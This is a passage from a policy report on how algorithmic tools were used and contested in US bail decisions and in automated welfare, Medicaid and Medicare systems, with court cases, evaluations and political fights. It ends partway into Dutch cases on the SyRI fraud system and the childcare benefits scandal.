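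The federal government has since focused on cash bail itself. On August 25, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*. It gave the attorney general 30 days to list the states and local governments that had substantially eliminated cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety. It also told federal agencies to identify which of those governments' grants and contracts they could suspend or end. Trump signed a separate order on Washington, D.C., the same day.

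The order threatens the funding of places that no longer use cash bail, whether or not an algorithm helped replace it. Illinois is an obvious target even though it has no mandatory score. California and Utah use risk scores but still have cash bail. A state that wants to protect its funding therefore has a reason to keep cash bail but little reason to drop its algorithm. Keeping both suits bail companies, and it preserves the two things California's reformers wanted to remove.

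## What evaluations of pretrial tools found, and how each side used them

Politicians in Iowa and Alaska decided what to do about their tools before researchers had finished studying them. Research from other states now gives a better idea of what risk scores do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, separates questions that people in bail fights often confuse. A tool may predict behavior reasonably well but no better than judges do. A tool that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions when they receive it only as advice, and even very good advice achieves little if judges ignore it.

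### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. The law professor Megan Stevenson measured what changed using data on more than a million criminal cases, and the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) gives her main findings. Judges set bail quite differently after the law, but only slightly more people got out of jail before trial. These changes shrank over time.

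The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after assessments became mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The effect on total releases was probably smaller, because some of the people who no longer had to post bail would have found the money anyway.

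Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Racial disparities in detention did not change once Stevenson allowed for different trends in different regions.

Almost anyone who disliked the tools could use these results. Reformers could point to the jails and the disparities, and bail agents to the missed court dates and new crimes. Supporters could answer that the judges had stopped following the tool. Stevenson did not think Kentucky's experience was a reason to abandon risk assessment.

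Supporters often promise better results than Kentucky got. The R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* repeats a forecast that an objective assessment could cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent and rearrests by 11.1 percent without any change in detention, but such a forecast depends on judges acting on the score.

Another Kentucky program automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses, with no bail. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) estimated that the program cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Automatic release seems to have reduced detention much more than giving judges a score did, though the result may not carry over to serious charges.

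### New Jersey's smaller jails

Supporters of the PSA usually cite New Jersey, whose reform took effect in January 2017. The New Jersey Courts' *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants* counts the people in jail awaiting trial:

| Date | People in jail before trial |
|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 9,235 |
| End of 2016, just before the law took effect | 7,271 |
| June 2019 | 4,997 |
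| June 2022 | 6,836 |
| June 2025 | 6,661 |

The number fell by 4,238 between the end of 2015 and June 2019, but 46 percent of that fall came before the law took effect. The reform may still explain part of the early decline, because some counties began trying out parts of it in mid-2016. The number rose later, after the pandemic halted jury trials and left people waiting longer.

The measured fall in New Jersey's pretrial jail population depends heavily on the starting date. In *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform*, Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, credits the reforms with a 20 percent fall between 2015 and 2022. Another of its publications puts the population only 2.5 percent below its level before the law took effect.

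Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, who work with the research organization MDRC, made a more careful estimate in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019). Arnold Ventures funded the study. They used nearly 1.8 million arrests to estimate the trend from 2009 to mid-2016, extended it into 2017, and compared it with what happened. Of the people arrested in July 2017, 1,150 spent at least ten days in jail, 36 percent fewer than the 1,804 predicted by the earlier trend. About as many people entered jail as before, because anyone charged on a warrant now had to wait there for a hearing, but they left sooner.

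Part of this improvement came from the police, who made 12.5 percent fewer arrests than the trend predicted, with most of the drop in arrests for minor public-order offenses. The reform introduced the PSA at the same time as detention without bail, a monitoring program and trial deadlines. Anderson and colleagues measured the effect of the whole package, so their results can't show how much the score contributed.

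Differences between counties suggest that detention depends heavily on factors other than the score. In the first half of 2025, judges detained 45 percent of the defendants charged on warrants in Atlantic County and 10 percent in Hudson County. Both counties used the same tool under the same law, though they may have had different kinds of cases.

### What judges do with a score

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a Utah trial in which researchers randomly chose which defendants' judges would see the PSA. The judges decided from paper files, so the researchers could see everything the judges had seen. *Man and machine* concludes from the available evidence that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

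Interviews help explain why the effects are small. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they used scores selectively. One judge went straight to the score when he had no time to read the file. Another dismissed a 62-year-old defendant's high score because it came from a long criminal record and the current charge was possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine. A third judge admitted citing scores to justify decisions that victims opposed.

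Like politicians, the judges feared blame for a release that went wrong more than for an unnecessary detention. A score can protect a judge who releases someone, but a judge who ignores a low score and orders detention has little to fear. These interviews can't show how common each practice is, and judges may describe their own conduct too favorably. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. But *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

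Judges who ignore a tool may still follow a pattern rather than treat each person individually. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined misdemeanor bail hearings in Harris County and found that small formulas could reproduce most judges' decisions. But some judges differed substantially, so similar defendants received different treatment. That inconsistency is a reasonable argument for a common tool, although a common written rule might achieve the same thing.

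### How a useful ranking can mislabel most high-risk people

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released person who was later arrested than to a randomly chosen one who was not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. Pretrial tools usually fall between the high 0.60s and the low 0.70s. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a research review by Zottola, Duhart Clarke and Lowder, called the tools' accuracy acceptable. Accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, but it was notably lower for defendants of color in three comparisons.

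Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, and police later charge 100 of them with a violent offense. An invented tool had sorted them like this:

| Risk label | People | Later charged with violence | Not charged | Share charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| High | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |

Taking one person from the 100 who were charged and one from the 900 who were not gives 90,000 possible pairs. The tool gave the charged person the higher label in 51,900 pairs and both people the same label in 25,200. Counting each tie as half gives 64,500 out of 90,000, an AUC of about 0.72, which is good for a pretrial tool.

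People labeled high-risk were six times as likely to face a violent charge as people labeled low-risk, but 150 of the 200 high-risk people faced no such charge. If the court had jailed all 200, it would have held those 150 unnecessarily and still released half of the people who faced a violent charge. A supporter of the tool can accurately cite the sixfold difference, and an opponent can accurately cite the 150 people who faced no violent charge.

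New Jersey Courts found that among released defendants charged in 2023, 20.3 percent of those with the PSA's violence flag faced a new violent charge, compared with 7.7 percent of those without it. About four in five flagged people therefore did not face one. But most people with the highest score for any new arrest (66.2 percent) did face a new charge. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that 63 percent of the people in Kentucky rated most likely to miss court showed up. None of these figures can show what detained people would have done.

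### Predictions from an older bail system

The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. It would stay the same if every predicted rate were twice the true rate. Koepke and Robinson argued in *Danger Ahead* in 2018 that tools were likely to overstate risk in this way. Developers train a tool on people released under an older system. If a state introduces the tool along with reforms that help people return to court, its predictions still reflect the old system. They called these "zombie predictions".

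In a New York City experiment that Koepke and Robinson cite, text-message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21 to 26 percent, depending on the message. A tool trained on earlier cases would not account for that improvement. They also cite evidence that pretrial detention makes later arrests and missed court dates more likely, so jailing fewer people might lower the risk that the tool predicts.

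In Denver and Mesa County, people in the highest risk category of Colorado's pretrial tool missed court and committed new offenses less often than its developers expected. The developers expected 49 percent of them to miss court. In Denver, 20 percent did in 2013 and 23 percent in 2014, and in Mesa County 15 percent did in 2014. The expected rate of new offenses was 42 percent, but the actual rates were between 18 and 28 percent.

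These gaps are large, but old data may not be the only cause. Judges may have detained the riskiest people in the highest category, which would make the released group look safer. The gaps are also smaller in the PSA figures that Koepke and Robinson give. In the PSA's highest category for missed court dates, the rate fell from 40 percent in the original data to 30 percent in later tests. In its highest category for new arrests, the rate fell from 55 to 52 percent.

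New Jersey's recent rates for that group, 58 to 66 percent, are higher than the original 55 percent, although longer waits for trial gave people more time to be charged again. The argument therefore seems stronger for missed court dates, which reminders can directly reduce, than for new arrests.

Koepke and Robinson also criticized the rules that turn scores into recommendations, which contain moral judgments that the public rarely debates. In May 2017, for example, New Jersey's attorney general lowered from 4 to 3 the score at which police could seek a warrant, and so a stay in jail. The tool's formula did not change. Koepke and Robinson wanted recent local data, regular updates and public oversight, but did not reject prediction altogether.

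### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes sides

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group, helped develop Colorado's tool with ten counties and the JFA Institute, a research group. The reform group also told courts across the country that a transparent, research-based tool could lower jail populations, reduce racial disparities and keep communities safer. It withdrew that advice on February 7, 2020, in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*.

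The institute's main reason was that the tools, "regardless of their science, brand, or age", use data that reflect structural racism, and that the tools then deepen the inequity. It also said it was disappointed by the results. Some places that adopted its approach released many more people and many others did not, but racial disparities persisted in both groups. Where reform had worked, the institute credited a commitment to jailing fewer people.

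The institute had always opposed using the tools to decide whom to detain, and it now also opposed using them to set release conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring. It acknowledged that civil-rights groups had raised these objections about three years earlier and that it had not really listened. This was awkward for courts and pretrial agencies that had adopted tools at its urging, and the institute offered to work with them.

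Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) objected in an open letter that became the article *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They argued that the evidence did not support the fears about accuracy, race and detention. In their view, the tools predict new crime well, including violent crime, even when there are differences between racial groups, and can reduce detention for both white people and people of color if courts use the results. Kentucky's experience suggests that it is hard to get courts to do so. Nineteen other researchers endorsed the letter. Other researchers, practitioners and advocates commented on drafts but chose not to endorse it.

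The two sides had worked closely together. Austin belonged to the JFA Institute, so the two organizations that had helped build Colorado's tool now disagreed about whether courts should use such tools. Monahan had run a project on pretrial risk with Koepke and Robinson. They all knew the research, so the dispute was at least partly about what counts as bias.

Koepke and Robinson explain one part of that problem using the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that the news organization ProPublica investigated in Broward County, Florida. Among people with a score of seven, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended, so a seven meant nearly the same risk for both groups. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool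 can't be equal on both measures.

Accuracy studies also usually compare scores with arrests or charges. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for everyone and still pass on that bias. The evidence from Desmarais and colleagues therefore doesn't answer the institute's main objection. But that objection doesn't show that judges are fairer without a score, and in Kentucky the disparities were about the same with or without one.

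### Whether the evidence changed anyone's position

The institute's statement also opposed cash bail, so the bail industry could use only half of its argument. In California, the industry's ballot campaign defended cash bail and called the algorithm "more biased against minorities and the poor." That claim compares the algorithm with the existing system, and Stevenson's findings don't support it, at least for Kentucky.

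In New Jersey, where the tool was already in use, the dispute was about crime and missed court dates. ACLU-NJ (2019) responded to claims that reform had made release too easy. It accused the bail industry of "fear mongering" and cited data showing that the state was no less safe and that defendants were no less likely to appear in court. Those claims supported keeping cash bail, as did the industry's warning in the other state that an algorithm would treat poor defendants too harshly.

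The reformers had also taken positions before much evidence existed on the tools' effects. Koepke and Robinson note that in May 2017 several national associations of defense lawyers called for validated tools everywhere. Human Rights Watch opposed the tools entirely that July, and more than 100 New York groups objected in November. Stevenson's study, one of the first to measure what happened in practice, appeared around the end of that year.

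The Pretrial Justice Institute is the clearest case of a group that changed its mind. Disappointing results seem to have played a part, but its main objection would apply however accurate the tools became. In Ohio, concerns about bias prevented support for making a tool mandatory, according to the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk Assessment Tool List* (2017). A concern about fairness, rather than a study of who stayed in jail, affected policy there.

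Most other groups used the evaluations to support what they already believed. An AUC of 0.72 is no reason for an organization to stop objecting to jailing people based on past arrests, nor are emptier jails a reason for a bail company to give up its income. The evidence matters most to people who will accept any method that safely reduces detention, and it supports automatic release more strongly than risk scores. Courts have mostly kept using scores anyway. According to a count that Esthappan cites, eleven states used them statewide in 2022, two years after the institute's reversal, and 228 counties in other states also used them.

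## Court cases over automated benefits in the United States

Bail companies fought California's law before it took effect because it would have ended their business. No comparable industry depends on how states award welfare, unemployment pay or home care. This suggests that opposition to automated eligibility systems would start later, after people have lost money or care, and would come from lawyers, caseworkers' unions and legislators of both parties. The business with the most at stake would probably be the vendor, which wants the system to continue. Cases from Indiana, Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho mostly fit this pattern.

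### Indiana's welfare contract

In late 2004 Mitch Daniels, Indiana's incoming Republican governor, began planning to replace what he called "America's worst welfare system". As the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) describes the plan, people would apply for benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid through a website or call center instead of meeting a caseworker, and a central operation would handle cases statewide. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies.

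Much of this was outsourcing and document scanning rather than an algorithm. The Indiana Daily Student (2007) reported that state merit staff still had to authorize food stamps, but that about two-thirds of the roughly 2,200 state employees involved in that work moved to the private partner in March 2007. The state had guaranteed them jobs there, hoping to avoid the loss of experienced staff that had damaged a similar project in Texas.

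Public-sector unions still fought the plan, but the project went ahead. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defended the contract in *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana*, complaining of "intense union opposition" and of a bill in Congress to stop states from contracting out any part of the food stamp program. The Reason Foundation also defended it in *Farm Bill, Privatization and Union Dues*, arguing that the old paper process had misspent $100 million a year.

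Problems appeared immediately in the first 12 counties, where call centers struggled and applications ran late. The state still extended the system to 59 of its 92 counties, and in December 2008 Daniels called it "far better than what preceded it". IBM had some excuses, since a recession had more than doubled unemployment, floods had hit the state, and officials had expanded the company's work 11 times.

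In mid-2009 the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote that it had received many complaints from advocates, attorneys, legislative offices and clients about long waits, people wrongly dropped from the rolls, and denials that didn't explain the right to appeal. CMS told Indiana that the state was breaking federal rules. In October the state canceled the contract and began moving decisions back to local offices. Daniels conceded that replacing caseworkers with call centers "just didn't work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011).

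Criticism then came from the governor's own party as well. Suzanne Crouch, a Republican state representative, said lawmakers remained skeptical of ACS, an IBM subcontractor, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Lawmakers*. Mitch Roob, the official who had overseen the project, was a former ACS executive. ACS still received a new eight-year contract worth $638 million.

Indiana and IBM spent the next decade in court over who owed whom. In 2012 a trial judge wrote that "Neither party deserves to win this case" and brought IBM's total award to $52 million, Law360 (2012) reported. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. The trial court then awarded Indiana $128 million and credited IBM with about $49.5 million in fees, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2019), which upheld most of the state's award. The damages compensated the state,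 not the people who had lost benefits, and because the case was a contract dispute, no one was required to count how many people that was.

In April 2025, Indiana's legislators were considering more frequent checks on Medicaid eligibility. Roob, who was running the welfare agency again, said it would handle them electronically with no extra staff. Cherrish Pryor, a Democratic representative, said she had no confidence in this after "the IBM debacle" (Louisville Public Media, 2025).

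### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's MiDAS system decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It wrongly accused people and fined some of them tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016). Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

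The 93 percent rate covers only reviewed cases that the computer had decided, the Associated Press (2017) noted, so it can't be applied to all 53,633. The rate was lower in a further review of about 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported that by May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent.

Of those reversals, 72 percent came about because the agency had assumed that workers earned their quarterly wages evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would be recorded as earning $500 every week. The worker would then appear to have hidden wages during eight weeks of real unemployment. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

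In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. Sander Levin, a Democratic member of Congress, said the fully automated process had violated federal law and demanded a review of every case it had decided. The state's auditor general found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Claimants also brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and the state announced a $20 million settlement of the case in October 2022.

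In 2023, when Democrats ran Michigan's executive branch, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to replace its "antiquated Snyder-era technology system" (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). Rick Snyder was the Republican governor when MiDAS began.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home help disabled Medicaid recipients needed with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In January 2016 the state began using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups to set the hours. The formula covered about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018), though not all of them lost hours.

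Legal Aid of Arkansas, which provides free lawyers to people with low incomes, represented seven recipients who sued in January 2017. They said the formula had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The court upheld a temporary order protecting them while the case continued.

One of the seven, Bradley Ledgerwood, had already appealed individually and won. A hearing officer overturned the cut to his hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, but the formula still applied to everyone else. An earlier federal case had also raised doubts about the software. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that the state's program and the formula's founder produced different results for the same client. Testimony by senior officials supports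 the lawyer Kevin De Liban's recollection that nobody on staff could explain the algorithm.

In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula, but only because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The department responded with an emergency rule that kept the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding 5 to 2 in April 2019. By then Arkansas had moved to a different assessment method.

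CMS, the federal agency that had helped end Indiana's system, made Arkansas's harder to end because it would not let the state simply go back to relying on nurses. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, CMS had approved the home-care program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. During the lawsuit, a CMS official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

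### Idaho's secret budgets

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual Medicaid budget for care at home or in the community. Twelve people sued in 2012 over how the state calculated it, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. They alleged that a secret formula had cut budgets by as much as 42 percent without explanation and put them at risk of having to live in institutions, Courthouse News reported. The ACLU of Idaho and a Boise law firm represented them, and the case grew to cover everyone in the program or applying to it.

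In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated the constitutional right to due process, according to a later record of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. This went further than the Arkansas ruling because the judge rejected the tool itself, not just how the state had introduced it. The judge also found the notices inadequate. One injunction restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*.

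A settlement in October 2016 required Idaho to build a new tool. The state missed deadlines in 2020 and 2022. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out the settlement and reports to the judge. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* shows the work still continued in September 2025.

Part of the delay concerned another secret, the manual for a commercial assessment that Idaho was considering. The publisher, AAIDD, did not let Medicaid recipients read the manual, and the state asked the court to allow that ban. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused in 2023, writing that such a ban "defies logic", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. A 2019 Idaho law guaranteed criminal defendants access to the workings of pretrial tools, but it did not cover Medicaid.

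### Who opposed these systems, and when

In Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, the recorded opposition came after the harm, mostly from claimants and their lawyers. But in Indiana, unions objected before most clients had dealt with the new system, because their members' jobs depended on the old one. Like bail agents, these caseworkers were an incumbent profession, but a much weaker one. They could not suspend the contract through a veto referendum, and the promise of private-sector jobs may have reduced the number willing to oppose the contract.

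The unions and the welfare clients both wanted caseworkers in local offices, the unions for the jobs and the clients for their food stamps, so their alliance was not an unlikely one. Legal aid lawyers and the ACLU also wanted what their clients wanted. None of the four cases involved a coalition like California's.

Opposition from both parties is clear only in Indiana, where Republicans objected after their own governor had admitted failure. Levin was a Democrat, and the Arkansas and Idaho disputes were fought mainly in court. Judges could act without a bipartisan majority, which suited clients who had few votes and little money.

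The vendors' role also varied. IBM fought hard, but over payment for a project the state had already ended. AAIDD wanted to keep its manual confidential. In Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, the state agency was the main defender in court, perhaps because it made the legal decision about benefits. A lawsuit against the agency could therefore have little effect on its software supplier.

### Systems that nobody sued over

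These four cases can't show how often automated benefits go wrong. A lawsuit needs someone who notices an error, a lawyer with time to take the case, and a legal claim that a judge can act on. Legal Aid of Arkansas asked for $8,007.30 to cover depositions in one federal case, and *K.W. v. Armstrong* has lasted more than a decade. Few people who lose a small food aid payment could find a lawyer willing to take on such a long or expensive case.

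The cases that reach court are therefore likely to involve large losses, such as nearly half of someone's home care. A system that wrongly denies many people $30 a month might do more total harm and never produce a lawsuit. Systems that work well would leave no court record either, so the absence of a famous case against the Illinois bot that processes unchanged SNAP reports doesn't show whether it works well or wrongly denies people small amounts.

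Courts also rule on narrower questions than whether a system is accurate. Arkansas lost over public notice, a requirement that applied however good or bad its formula was. Michigan's best error figures came from the agency's review of its files. Such audits can include people who never complained, but an agency has to agree to them or a legislature has to require them.

### Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model is a useful comparison because a large profession does have income at stake. The model requires prior authorization, or approval before treatment, for services that rarely needed it before in traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a different technology company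 reviewing requests in each state.

The GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, explains the process. A doctor can ask for approval before a procedure. If the company refuses and the doctor performs the procedure anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the patient or doctor can appeal. If the doctor doesn't ask, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The federal health department has called the model voluntary. According to Medical Economics (2026), the GAO called doctors' participation "largely involuntary".

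The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they deny requests. If the share were, hypothetically, 10 percent, a company would earn $1,000 for denying a $10,000 implant and nothing for approving it. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes three safeguards that CMS added. A human clinician must review every denial, companies with poor quality scores lose some pay, and a company earns nothing for a case that the patient wins on appeal, though this last safeguard works only if someone appeals.

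The administration says the selected services are prone to fraud or misuse, and that checking them protects patients as well as money. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours each way every quarter for a spinal injection. He told Tahir (2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*) that under the pilot he spent ten hours on the road to get one injection, because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval.

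### Doctors and hospitals object early

CMS announced WISeR on July 1, 2025, and doctors' groups objected within weeks, almost half a year before any patient needed an approval. Their objections came much earlier in the process than the lawsuits in Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, as one would expect of an incumbent profession. In November, 33 physician organizations signed a letter to the House Appropriations Committee, published by the American Association of Neurological Surgeons (AANS, 2025). They asked for a delay until at least 2027, disclosure of the algorithms, and an end to payments that reward denials. They also asked for exemptions for doctors with good records, which would help their members more directly.

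Some signers represent specialists in spine care and nerve stimulation, who perform procedures that WISeR reviews. That gives them a financial reason to oppose it, but many patients want those procedures, and the interests of doctors and patients often coincide. They conflict when a doctor recommends an expensive procedure that won't help, which is what WISeR is supposed to catch.

Physician and hospital groups didn't agree on an alternative. The American College of Physicians (2025) supported using methods such as prior authorization to reduce waste if the methods were based on evidence and respected doctors' judgment. The American Hospital Association (2025) asked for changes and a delay of at least six months. It also wanted the companies to receive flat fees, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA pushes CMS to delay Medicare prior authorization pilot* (2025). The Federation of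 American Hospitals (2025), which represents for-profit hospitals, told CMS to abandon the program.

Patients' advocates had already objected to similar practices in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Some argued that AI tools alone were making decisions there, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that earns no income from medical care, sued CMS in March 2026. The lawsuit seeks records and does not try to stop the pilot, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

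In September, Cohen (2026) published about 1,000 pages of records from the lawsuit for the EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, and described delays, denials and reports of patient harm. More than 800 further pages followed in October, and Hanson examined the CMS letters among them, which went to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Ohio's company missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start.

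These letters show administrative failure, but they don't establish that patients lost care they needed. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two. Hospitals have an interest in the answer, but it is easier to check how long patients waited than whether a denial was medically wrong. The Medicare Policy Initiative, citing the Washington Post, noted that in Texas the company initially approved about 62 percent of requests, and 84 percent after a physician's review. The gap suggests that the first stage stopped many requests that a doctor then found acceptable.

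### A unanimous committee and a party-line Senate

Politicians from both parties have voted against WISeR. In September 2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee unanimously adopted an amendment by Lois Frankel, a Democrat, to block funding for the pilot, but Congress left the amendment out of the final spending law. Democrats, including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lloyd Doggett, had already written to CMS against the pilot, and others introduced a bill to ban it.

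In May 2026 the GAO decided that WISeR counted as a rule, so CMS should have sent it to Congress before starting it. The decision let Democrats force a Senate vote on repeal. In June, the House committee approved another ban on funding (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). But on July 16 the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up Democrat Ron Wyden's repeal resolution.

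House Republicans on the committee could object to the pilot in a spending bill their own party controlled. Passing Wyden's resolution would have been a direct defeat for a Republican administration, which may be why no Republican senator supported it. Crosson's finding that interest groups have aligned themselves with one party or the other suggests a similar difficulty for the doctors, who need votes from both parties but can't do much to protect Republicans from the White House.

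The involvement of an established profession therefore led to earlier opposition but did not stop the program. Doctors and hospitals have far more money and public standing than Arkansas's home-care recipients, but they had no procedure like California's referendum to suspend WISeR during the dispute. Their main gain so far came in April 2026, when CMS announced a delay for two of the services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure.

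In early December 2026, WISeR was still running in all six states. The committee's spending bill had stalled, and the temporary law that replaced it did not change the pilot but was due to expire on December 11. Opponents could try again to cut the pilot's funding in the next spending bill, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers on January 3. Without a change, the pilot will continue until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

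## Court rulings and public inquiries in the Netherlands, Australia and Britain

American lawsuits over automated benefits mostly settled narrow points, such as whether an agency had given proper notice. A Dutch court went further in February 2020 and rejected the whole law behind a national fraud-detection system. Official inquiries in the Netherlands and Australia then examined how two other systems had kept harming people for years. Under Britain's newest system, banks must check the accounts of people on benefits. It is too new to have had an inquiry, but parliamentary records show what banks and privacy campaigners each wanted changed.

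### SyRI's secret risk model

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* describes System Risk Indication, or SyRI, as a legal instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies such as a city council, the tax authority and the benefits agency asked the social affairs minister to approve each project, which covered one area, typically a poor neighborhood. A data bureau then linked their files, using codes in place of names. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing, education and health insurance.

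A risk model searched the linked files for suspicious combinations, such as a claim for housing support at one address when other records suggested that the person lived elsewhere. The bureau restored the names of flagged people and passed them to ministry analysts, who decided which ones to report to the agencies. A report marked the person as worth investigating but did not stop their benefit. It could stay on file for two years, and the government did not tell the person that it existed.

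The seven claimants included five organizations, named in the Hague District Court's *Uitspraak Nº C-09-550982-HA ZA 18-388 (English)* (2020): a committee of human-rights lawyers, two privacy groups, an association of independent therapists and a national council of benefit clients. The other two were the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, who brought the case publicity. The country's largest trade union federation also took part (Jacobson, 2020, *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules*). Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, sent the judges a brief warning of "significant potential threats to human rights", according to ASIL, an association of international lawyers.

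These groups had different stakes, since therapists worry about patients' records and a union has members who might be flagged. But they all wanted SyRI to end and none wanted a worse system in its place, so they had much less to disagree about than the opponents of California's bail law.

The judges tested the law against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with it for a good reason, but only in proportion to that reason. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020) summarizes the case as weighing the state's interests against the intrusion. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a good reason and that a government may use new technology to do it, but held that a government doing so has a special responsibility to get the balance right.

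SyRI failed in court mainly because nobody outside the government could check it. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behavior. It told the court that SyRI did not use self-learning software, but the judges could not verify this. They also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighborhoods. They declared the legislation not binding (Dommering, 2020), and the state did not appeal.

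The SyRI ruling is narrower than suggested by OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, which predicted that it would resonate far beyond the country. The judges did not forbid the government to link data, so a law with more openness and stronger safeguards might survive. The secrecy that led the court to strike down SyRI also kept it from finding out how many people the system had wrongly flagged.

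### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A much larger scandal was coming to light at the same time. The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs as an allowance, and the tax authority recovers any overpayment. For years it did so on an all-or-nothing basis. A family that had received €12,000 but could not prove it had paid its own €600 share might have to return all of it. Officials treated many such families as fraudsters and refused them payment plans, and some lost their homes.

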